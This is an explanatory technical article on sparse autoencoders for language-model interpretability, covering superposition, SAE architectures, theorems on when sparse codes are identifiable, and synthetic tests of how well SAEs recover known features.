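# Sparse autoencoders: whether their features are disentangled and interpretable, and how well they serve feature extraction and model adaptation

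## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would disentangled, interpretable features be?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal vectors of a larger network, usually a language model. It converts each vector into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, then reconstructs the original from the few nonzero entries. The entries of the long vector are called *latents*. SAEs became the best-known tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, because many latents seem to represent recognisable concepts, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Researchers disagree about how far to trust that appearance. They also disagree about what SAEs are useful for, since simpler tools can outperform an SAE even when its latents are interpretable, and some tasks don't require interpretability.

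### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it has one vector per token, called the *activation*. Each layer adds its output to this vector and passes the sum to the next layer. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google often used in this literature, has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers. Any information the model computes about a token and passes on at that position, such as that the token is inside a quotation or that the sentence is French, must be encoded in those numbers.

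Some *neurons*, the individual units in the model's feed-forward layers, carry one such fact each. A unit that responds to only one concept is *monosemantic*. Other neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

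The leading explanation is *superposition*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents a *feature*, a property of the input that it computes and uses, as a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then a weighted sum,

$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

where $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all stand at right angles, so each feature shows up faintly when the network reads off another. This interference costs little when features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent on any given input, because features that seldom occur together seldom get in each other's way.

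Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were sparse enough, it represented all five, spread like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 adds 0.31 to the value recovered for each neighbour and a negative amount to the values for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative amounts, and a learned offset of −0.31 cancels the positive ones. If two features that are not neighbours occur together, each gets a value of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the offset and ReLU reduce to zero. The absent feature between them receives 0.31 twice, so the network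 wrongly outputs a positive value for it. This error occurs only when those two features coincide, which is rare when features are sparse.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real language models, and superposition does not account for every polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on one context, the model predicts that context's token correctly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron does better even without superposition. This reasoning, along with failed attempts to train models with monosemantic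 neurons, led the Anthropic team towards analysing ordinary models after training. The case against neurons is also weaker than it looked in 2023, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations really are sparse sums of directions, one can try to learn the directions from the activations alone. For an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $m$ latents, with $m$ much larger than $n$, the SAE's encoder computes

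$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

and its decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i.$$

Each row of the encoder matrix tests the activation for one pattern, and $z_i$ is how strongly latent $i$ responds. The *decoder vector* $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and the two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Many papers also call the latents "features". *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses "latent" for what the SAE learned and "feature" for what the model is supposed to contain. This usage is safer because the two may not match.

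Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The language model stays frozen. Training uses no labels, and the loss doesn't measure meaning or how later layers use the activation.

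For a single latent $z$ whose decoder vector has length 1, if the activation contains $a$ units of that direction, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$. This is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero when $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. The penalty therefore removes weak responses, as intended, but it also makes strong ones too small, a side effect that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. The decoder vectors have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every latent and doubling every decoder vector.

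What researchers actually want to limit is *L0*, the number of latents active on a token. A count gives training no gradient to follow, so the L1 penalty stands in for it. The main ways of enforcing sparsity are these:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty charges for the summed size of the latents, as above.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary.
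- BatchTopK applies the same cut across a whole batch of tokens, so that $k$ becomes an average and some tokens get more latents than others.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, zeroes anything below it and passes the rest through at full strength, with a training penalty on L0 itself.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activation on its own.

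Rajamanoharan and colleagues' Gated SAE is similar to JumpReLU. It computes whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is, and applies the penalty only to whether it is active. This removed the shrinkage, and the Gated SAE needed about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), TopK also beat the ReLU design, by a margin that grew with the size of the SAE.

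Another problem with large dictionaries is *dead latents*, which stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures. They kept this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct some of the remaining error.

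Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder to stronger sparse decomposition algorithms, partly because it can handle billions of activations and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm could find structure that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is built much like one of the model's own feed-forward layers, so the model can plausibly recover whatever the SAE can.

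### One SAE in numbers

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 32 latents for every activation dimension, or 73,728 in all. In one setting, about 160 latents are active per token, or one in 460. The encoder and decoder matrices together have about 340 million weights for a single layer, while the whole language model has between two and three billion. Training on 500 million tokens of web text took about 12 hours on one data-centre GPU.

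The usual measure of how well such an SAE copies its input is *explained variance*,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always answering with the average activation. Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAEs reached about 0.85. A smaller one from the Gemma Scope collection, with 16,384 latents at the same layer, reaches 0.75 according to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page.

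A second kind of test replaces the model's real activation with the reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. For that smaller SAE, Neuronpedia reports that the loss rises from 2.94 to 3.05. Deleting the activation raises it to 12.44, so the SAE scores 0.99 on a scale where 0 is deletion and 1 is the original activation. This scale can make an SAE look better than it is. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 0.982, yet GPT-4 running on the reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

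Neither L0 nor explained variance measures whether features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a latent for every point in the space, without finding any structure. SAEs rely on the assumption that, at moderate sizes, the most efficient sparse code uses the model's own features. Theorems support this assumption only under conditions that real activations may not meet.

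### Where the method comes from

The idea is older than language models. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied *sparse coding*, in which an algorithm learns a dictionary that can rebuild each patch of a natural image from a few entries. The entries it learned resembled the edge detectors of the visual cortex. Andrew Ng's 2011 course notes described an autoencoder with a loss term that kept the activity of its hidden units low, and in 2013 Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed the k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the $k$ largest units and which Gao and colleagues later revived as TopK. SPINE, published in 2017, applied sparse autoencoders to word vectors to make them readable. Work on language models grew quickly in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents and Cunningham and colleagues separately published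 similar results. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a year later Anthropic had scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI to GPT-4, where one latent fired on remarks about human imperfection. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope the same year. Its successor covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, although the team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had by then deprioritized fundamental research on SAEs.

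### Four claims that come apart

To call a latent interpretable or disentangled can mean any of four things, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

| Term | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic | The latent responds to one concept | It also fires on unrelated text |
| Compact | The concept sits in one latent | Other latents carry part of it |
| Describable | A person can say when the latent fires | No description predicts its activity |
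| Selective | Changing the latent changes only that concept | Other concepts shift as well |

Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent is close to monosemantic, at least at high activity, and can be described in two words, but the concept is not compact, since other latents cover parts of it. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. In a random sample of text, the latent missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, five times, and a different latent fired in exactly those places. Another latent covers the first half of characters that the model's tokenizer splits in two. Tracking only the main latent would therefore miss a good deal of Arabic.

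The same latent looks fairly selective. Switching it off made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, and the only other effect was better prediction of some punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. But Bricken and colleagues picked this latent because it was easy to analyse, and latents in a one-layer model affect the output almost directly, which leaves little room for side effects.

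In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject domain, and examined SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B and a smaller model. Most latents were monosemantic, meaning they tracked a single concept, but it took around ten latents to identify each concept. When the researchers amplified the best latent for one concept, the other concepts often changed too, so a monosemantic latent need not be selective in its effects. This is unsurprising because the SAE's loss function compares activations at one layer, while selectivity depends on how all the later layers use the direction that the latent adds.

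How easily a latent can be described is also only loosely related to its other properties. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles. Such a latent would be easy to describe accurately but would still mix two concepts. Conversely, a model may well rely on a pattern in text that people have no word for, and a latent could track that pattern faithfully even if nobody could label it. Researchers usually test a description by having a language model use it to predict which texts activate the latent, but a good score on this test is not direct evidence of selectivity.

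All four claims also presuppose an answer to what counts as *one* concept. Arabic script could be one concept, or the article, the first halves of characters and the remainder could be three. Zhang and Wang work through the consequences for dictionary size. At any fixed level of detail, a layer has some right number of concepts. A dictionary with fewer latents must omit or merge concepts, and one with more must leave latents idle or duplicate concepts. Nobody knows the right number for a real model, so a verdict of "polysemantic" or "redundant" partly reflects the level of detail the evaluator chose.

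Researchers debated similar distinctions for image models before language models became the main subject. In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) called a code "modular" if each dimension carries information about at most one factor, which corresponds to monosemantic here, and "explicit" if a simple rule recovers each factor from the code. Their definition of disentanglement included both properties but not compactness, which requires each factor to be encoded in only one or a few dimensions. They gave the example of an object's orientation. Encoding it as the sine and cosine of the angle takes two numbers, but it places 359 degrees next to 1 degree, which a single number cannot do. By their definition, an SAE that spreads a concept over several latents can still be disentangled, even though no single latent represents the whole concept.

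*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) addresses control by defining *restrictiveness*, under which changing one part of the code changes only the matching factor. It distinguishes this property from both modularity and compactness. It also notes that if two factors tend to occur together in the data, a latent that copies the first perfectly will still carry information about the second, and so will look impure in any test based on correlation. In the weaker sense, a disentangled dictionary holds separate concepts in separate latents, and the stronger sense also requires selectivity.

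### Three uses and their rivals

*Feature extraction* means reading the latents, either to detect a known concept in a text or to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for. For known concepts, the main alternative is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on activations that people have labelled for the concept. An SAE is trained without labels, which is its main advantage over a probe but a disadvantage when labels are easy to get.

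*Compression* means storing the few active latents instead of the full vector. In the Gemma example, each of the 160 active latents needs 17 bits for its position in the dictionary and 16 bits for its strength, which comes to 660 bytes in total. The full activation takes 4,608 bytes at 16 bits per number, so the latents use about a seventh of the space. However, reconstructing the vector requires a large decoder and loses some information.

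*Adaptation* means changing how the model behaves, for one run or permanently. *Steering* does it by altering activations while the model runs and leaving the weights alone. A common way to choose the alteration is *difference-in-means*: average the activations on examples with the concept, subtract the average on examples without it, and add a multiple of the result. Steering with an SAE comes to nearly the same operation. One changes latent $i$ from $z_i$ to a new value $z_i'$, decodes, and adds back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Since the decoder is linear, everything else cancels and the steered activation is

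$$x + (z_i' - z_i)\, d_i.$$

An SAE therefore improves on difference-in-means only if $d_i$ is a better direction to push in. For permanent changes, the benchmark is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weight matrices and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them.

These uses depend on the four claims to very different degrees. Compression needs only a faithful reconstruction from few latents, so it depends on none of them. Detecting a known concept requires latents that respond to it reliably, though a classifier can combine ten of them if the concept is spread out. Discovery is worth little unless someone can describe what was found. Steering through a single latent requires the most, because a side effect on another concept is a fault in the product, even if the latent seemed to track only one concept when people were just reading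 it.

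## Why would sparsity separate concepts, and when is success guaranteed?

An SAE's loss does not measure meaning, so the reason to expect one concept per latent is an argument about what activations are made of:

1. A model represents each concept as a direction, and an activation is a weighted sum of the directions for the concepts present.
2. Out of a very large number of concepts, only a few are present at any one token.
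3. The code that rebuilds the activation from the fewest directions is therefore the one the model itself used.

Whether activations really are sparse sums of directions has to be tested empirically on language models. If they are, whether the sparsest code is the true one is a mathematical question that depends on how much the directions overlap, how many are active at once and how varied the data are.

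### Three directions in a plane

Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount $t$ to all three coefficients changes the code but not the activation. For example, an activation equal to $d_1$ has the code $(1, 0, 0)$, but also $(1+t,\, t,\, t)$ for every positive $t$. All of these codes have zero reconstruction error, but the L1 penalty favors $(1, 0, 0)$ because the latents add up to $1 + 3t$, which is smallest at $t = 0$.

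The same reasoning can also give a wrong answer. Suppose the model had combined all three concepts, with strengths $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$. Subtracting 0.3 from each gives $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$, which produces the same activation at a lower penalty, so the sparsest code leaves out a concept that was present. If latents cannot be negative, the sparsest code in this plane is correct exactly when at most two concepts are active. In higher dimensions, more concepts can be active before two codes can produce the same activation, but there is always a limit.

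### Why the data alone cannot settle it

Some assumption like sparsity is unavoidable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied models that explain images through a few independent hidden factors, such as an object's shape and position. They asked whether an algorithm could recover the factors from the images alone. The difficulty is easiest to see with two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ that both follow a standard bell curve. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

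$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2},$$

which are also independent and also follow a standard bell curve, although each one mixes both original factors. A generator that first undoes the rotation makes exactly the same images from $u$ as the original generator made from $z$. An algorithm that sees only images cannot tell which pair is real, and a code that separates $z_1$ from $z_2$ necessarily mixes $u_1$ with $u_2$.

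Locatello and colleagues' theorem extends this to any independent factors with a probability density. Infinitely many alternative sets of factors always fit the data equally well, even though every factor in them depends on all the originals. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help. The problem also appeared in practice. Across more than 12,000 trained models, the random seed and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and Locatello and colleagues found no way to identify the good models without labels.

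The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so a method may still succeed when its assumptions fit the data. An SAE assumes a linear decoder and a sparse code. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are each zero 90% of the time, independently. Then 18% of inputs have exactly one active factor. After the 45-degree rotation, each of those inputs has two nonzero entries, and the average number of active entries rises from 0.2 to about 0.38. Training that favors sparse codes can therefore rule out the rotated code. (The theorem doesn't cover this case anyway, since a factor that is exactly zero most of the time has no density.) But the data must fit the sparsity assumption, because a TopK SAE returns a sparse code for any activations, even those with no underlying sparse structure.

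### When is the sparsest code unique?

Researchers in signal processing worked on this question long before SAEs, under the name of sparse dictionary learning. Let $m$ be the number of directions in the dictionary and $k$ the largest number active at once. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) requires that no two different codes with $k$ or fewer active entries produce the same vector, a property known as the spark condition. It then proves that

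$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

suitably chosen samples are enough. Any other dictionary of $m$ directions that reproduces them with equally sparse codes must be the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries.

With ten directions and two active, $N$ is 4,050. For an SAE like the one Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active, $N$ is roughly $10^{990}$, far more than the 500 million tokens they had. *New Guarantees for Blind Compressed Sensing* (2015) cites a smaller requirement of $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ samples spread evenly over every possible combination of active entries, but that is still about $10^{496}$ for the same SAE. The classical theorem therefore gives no guarantee at this scale, though an SAE could still succeed with fewer samples, because these numbers are sufficient but not necessary.

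Later results need weaker conditions. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) reduced the number of samples needed to the order of $m^3/(m-k)^2$, but only for dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions, which excludes superposition. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) is much closer to the situation of an SAE, because it allows noise and shows that some or all of the true directions are recoverable even if the spark condition fails, the assumed dictionary is too large, or the data contain far fewer combinations.

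*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) addresses the problem that nobody knows how many directions a real model uses. It assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ directions, that no combination of up to $2K$ directions nearly cancels out, and that every set of $K$ concepts occurs together with sufficiently varied strengths. Under those assumptions, the true dictionary is the only efficient one. No other dictionary can represent the activations exactly with fewer active directions, and any dictionary with fewer directions in total needs at least twice as many active ones on some inputs.

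A second theorem covers an SAE too small to hold every concept. It guarantees that the SAE recovers each concept whose frequency is at least some constant times the combined frequency of all concepts outside the $m$ most common. Peng and colleagues explain the idea with vocabulary. Someone who usually sees a tree next to a sidewalk could save space with the single word "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree standing alone. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better as long as each thing sometimes appears without the other. If frequencies fall with the square of a concept's rank, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of concepts certain to be recovered, though simulated SAEs recovered many more than the theorem guarantees.

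The theory predicts that SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different data, should share their most common features. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. About 70% of the decoder vectors in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their decoder vectors, against at most 15% for principal components, which a standard method finds without sparsity. Two vectors matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. This threshold is loose, but a match is very unlikely to arise by chance in thousands of dimensions. The results are good evidence that SAEs find common structure, but weaker evidence that the model itself uses the directions they find, because different SAEs could make the same mistakes.

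An SAE can also recover the dictionary without recovering the codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate while activating different latents. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in random seed on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. After they paired up the latents, the decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of latents active on a token overlapped by only 40%.

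They also proved that two training runs will nearly agree on both dictionary and codes if reconstruction error is low, the directions active on any two inputs are together close to orthogonal, no two directions always occur together, and their strengths vary enough. Unlike the classical conditions, near-orthogonality has to hold only for combinations that occur in the data, so researchers can measure it. Agreement between runs does not show that the dictionary is correct.

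### Where real activations break the conditions

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved that features are identifiable if, among other conditions, the fraction of its occurrences that any feature shares with any other is well below $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ features, or 0.37% for 73,728 features. Concepts often overlap far more than this, and some overlap completely. Every text about potatoes is also about food, so the potato feature shares 100% of its occurrences with the food feature. In one SAE with 131,072 latents, Peng and colleagues counted 114,762 pairs in which one latent's activity implied the other's.

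Their theory tolerates this, but only in part. Let $a_p$ be the direction for food and $a_c$ the direction for potatoes, with strengths $z_p$ and $z_c$. For any $\lambda \geq 0$,

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p).$$

The two sides describe the same activation, and each coefficient is nonzero on the same texts in both, because $z_c$ is positive only where $z_p$ is. The data can therefore determine when the potato latent should fire, but not how much of the food direction its decoder vector should contain. This hardly matters for detecting potatoes, but it matters a great deal for steering, which adds the decoder vector to the activation.

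Other conditions also fail in practice. Chen and colleagues assume that the number of active features is a small constant, whereas SAEs commonly use dozens or hundreds of latents per token. Exact uniqueness theorems require perfect reconstruction, but Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs left about 15% of the variance unexplained. Trained dictionaries also often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, which the classical theory does not allow because the two cancel when combined. These pairs arise because latents cannot be negative. When Nelson and colleagues allowed negative values, so that one direction could serve for both, the overlap in active latents between runs on Pythia-160M rose from 40% to 63%.

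The assumption that each concept has one direction is better supported, but it may not hold for every concept. Mueller and colleagues found that linear probes could detect each of their four concepts separately. They also note that a concept with several possible values, such as subject domain, may need more than one dimension.

### Putting the sparsity somewhere else

Correlated concepts are less of a problem when the sparsity is in the decoder rather than the code. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) uses a decoder in which each measurement in the data depends on only a few hidden factors, as each word in a document relates to only a few topics. If every factor has at least two "anchor" measurements that depend on it alone and in the same way, the data determine each factor up to a rescaling of its values, under some further technical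 conditions. The factors may be correlated and the decoder may be nonlinear. In a test with seven measurements and two factors with a correlation of 0.6, the method recovered both factors, while an ordinary variational autoencoder recovered only one well.

This theorem does not carry over to SAEs. It assumes fewer factors than measurements, whereas an SAE assumes many more concepts than dimensions. In a language model, an anchor would be a single activation coordinate that responds to only one concept, and superposition gives little reason to expect two such coordinates for every concept.

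*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) instead assumes that *changes* are sparse. The autoencoder trains on the difference between the activations of two texts that differ in only a few concepts. For example, "She walks home" and "She walked home" differ mainly in tense, so subtracting their activations removes most of what they share. If the method recovers the shifts up to order and scale, each latent gives a steering vector for one concept.

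The paper also shows why a weaker guarantee would not be enough. Suppose the learned vectors are only linear mixtures of the true concept directions $a_j$, so that the $k$-th one is

$$v_k = \sum_j L_{jk}\, a_j.$$

If the mixing matrix $L$ is invertible, a linear classifier can still recover every concept from the code without error, but adding $v_k$ to an activation may change every concept at once. An SAE could therefore pass any test based on linear classifiers and be useless for editing one concept at a time.

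When Mueller and colleagues deliberately correlated pairs of concepts in the training data, most methods, including supervised probes, got worse once the correlation passed 0.5. Shift autoencoders held steady until it reached 1.0, where the two concepts always occur together and no method could separate them without further assumptions. Unlike an ordinary SAE, however, a shift autoencoder needs someone to supply suitable pairs of texts.

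### Does training find the true code?

Even if the true code is the unique best solution, gradient descent may stop somewhere else. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two features at right angles, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and an SAE with two latents. The first latent adds up both coordinates and has the decoder vector $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The second is dead, meaning it never fires. Either feature on its own produces the output $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, with a squared error of ½. One latent per feature would reconstruct both perfectly, but the gradient is zero because no small change to the first latent reduces the error and the dead latent gets no training signal.

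Such a stopping point provably exists for every way of dividing the features into groups that one layer can implement, as long as at least one latent responds to several features. A hierarchy of concepts allows some especially awkward groupings, including absorption, in which a specific latent responds in place of a general one on some inputs. The example also suggests restarting dead latents as a remedy, and doing so on Llama 3.1 8B gave a lower final loss.

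Although training can get stuck, a TopK SAE still recovered about 85% of the features on synthetic data built to fit the theory. The analysis relies on an approximation that treats features as occurring one at a time. The bound on the approximation's error grows with the square of the average number of active features and becomes uninformative once that average reaches one. An SAE uses far more latents than that on a real token.

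Chen and colleagues proved the opposite kind of result, that a particular training algorithm does find every feature. The algorithm fixes each latent's offset so that it fires on a chosen fraction $p$ of inputs. The proof needs feature directions drawn at random from a bell curve, features of roughly balanced frequency, and an output scale so small that latents learn independently of one another. It also needs an enormous SAE, with about

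$$M \geq n\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{1/h^2}$$

latents for $n$ features, where $h$ measures how strongly a feature shows up when it is present. With three equally strong features per input, $h^2$ is 1/3, so a firing rate of 1% calls for a million latents per feature. In their simulations three per feature were plenty. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to something their proof leaves out: in ordinary training, once one latent has learned a feature, the feature disappears from the reconstruction error and the other latents stop chasing it.

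### Can a one-layer encoder compute it?

Finding the sparsest code for a given dictionary is NP-hard in general. Practical algorithms such as orthogonal matching pursuit work step by step. At each step, orthogonal matching pursuit picks the direction that best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, then refits the strengths of all the directions chosen so far. An SAE's encoder computes each latent in a single step, by taking a weighted sum and applying a cutoff.

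A ReLU encoder cannot recover the correct latent values even for the three directions in the plane. Write the activation as $(x_1, x_2)$ and suppose $d_1$ is active together with one other direction. If the other is $d_2$, the correct value for the first latent is $x_1 + x_2/\sqrt3$. If it is $d_3$, the correct value is $x_1 - x_2/\sqrt3$. A ReLU latent applies the same formula whenever it is on, so it cannot be right in both cases. TopK and JumpReLU latents have the same limitation.

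*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an SAE without offsets or an L1 penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. It proves that for arrangements like this one, the true directions minimise the loss. The encoder then measures how far the activation points along each direction, rather than finding the sparsest code. An activation with true code $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$ and sparsest code $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ is encoded as $(0.3, 0, 0)$, so the SAE loses two of the three concepts even though its dictionary is correct.

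The problem disappears when only one concept is active. For example, $d_1$ alone gives $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ before the ReLU and $(1, 0, 0)$ after it. So Cui and colleagues could prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no input has two features active together. It isn't enough for each feature to be rare, because in a large dictionary many latents are active at once even if each is rarely active.

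Random directions in a large space overlap far less than these three, but the overlaps add up. With 40 equally strong directions active in 768 dimensions, a typical inactive latent picks up interference of about 0.23 times the strength of an active one. Among 4,000 inactive latents, the largest interference is around 0.8 times that strength, which makes the affected latent hard to tell from an active one. Nelson and colleagues tested a case much like this, with 4,096 random concepts in 768 dimensions and SAEs that allowed negative latents. The sets of active latents from two training runs overlapped by 49% when the SAE's own encoder computed the codes, and by 91% when orthogonal matching pursuit computed them from the same dictionaries. The overlap reached 99.7% when they used an encoder with five rounds of correction and also trained the SAE to keep its directions close to orthogonal.

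On Pythia-160M, the better encoder gave the most accurate reconstructions of any design Nelson and colleagues tried, but the overlap between runs fell from 53% to 38%. They attribute this drop to the difficulty of training the encoder. Another possibility is that real activations often have no single sparsest code, so a stronger encoder can find more good codes. The results for matching pursuit also suggest this. For the SAEs with negative latents, matching pursuit's codes overlapped by only 40% between runs on Pythia-160M, against 63% for the one-layer encoder, which it had easily beaten on synthetic data.

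## Do sparse autoencoders recover concepts that are known in advance?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's dictionary against, so researchers test SAEs in cases where they know at least some of the features. Some generate artificial activations from directions they picked themselves. They then know every feature, but the activations may not resemble a real model's. Others use a real model's activations, and either feed it sentences whose tense and subject they control or study a task whose mechanism earlier work has traced through the model. These tests cover only a few concepts.

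### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and generated each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is its strength, usually close to 1. On average 20 features are present. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the truth. A feature counts as recovered here if some decoder vector has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, an angle of less than 37 degrees.

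In one version of the experiment, every feature appears in 0.625% of samples. In the other, frequencies range from about 6% to three in a million, closer to the long tail that researchers see in real SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the same four architectures on SynthSAEBench, a larger artificial dataset with correlated features. For that dataset, the table gives the average cosine similarity between true features and their nearest latents.

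| Architecture | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies | SynthSAEBench, 20 active latents | SynthSAEBench, 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The three architectures that failed with equal frequencies still had an explained variance of about 0.67. With long-tailed frequencies, all four reached about 0.71.

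A rough calculation shows how an SAE can reach an explained variance of 0.67 without finding the true directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so it accounts for 0.35², or 12%, of the vector's squared length. Repeating the choice 20 times, each time on the remainder, leaves about $0.88^{20}$, or 8%, unexplained. Random directions could therefore reach an explained variance of around 0.9 if the 20 were chosen well. An SAE's one-layer encoder selects directions less well, but training can move them to compensate.

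Reconstruction is an even weaker guide to feature recovery when feature frequencies are long-tailed. The most common 8% of features supply about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE that learns only those has captured more than half of what there is to reconstruct. TopK's recovery of 43% of features is better than it sounds, because the most common 43% supply nearly 99% of occurrences, and most of the features it missed appear in fewer than one sample in a thousand. Yet TopK's explained variance was no higher than that of the architectures that recovered 7% to 9% of features.

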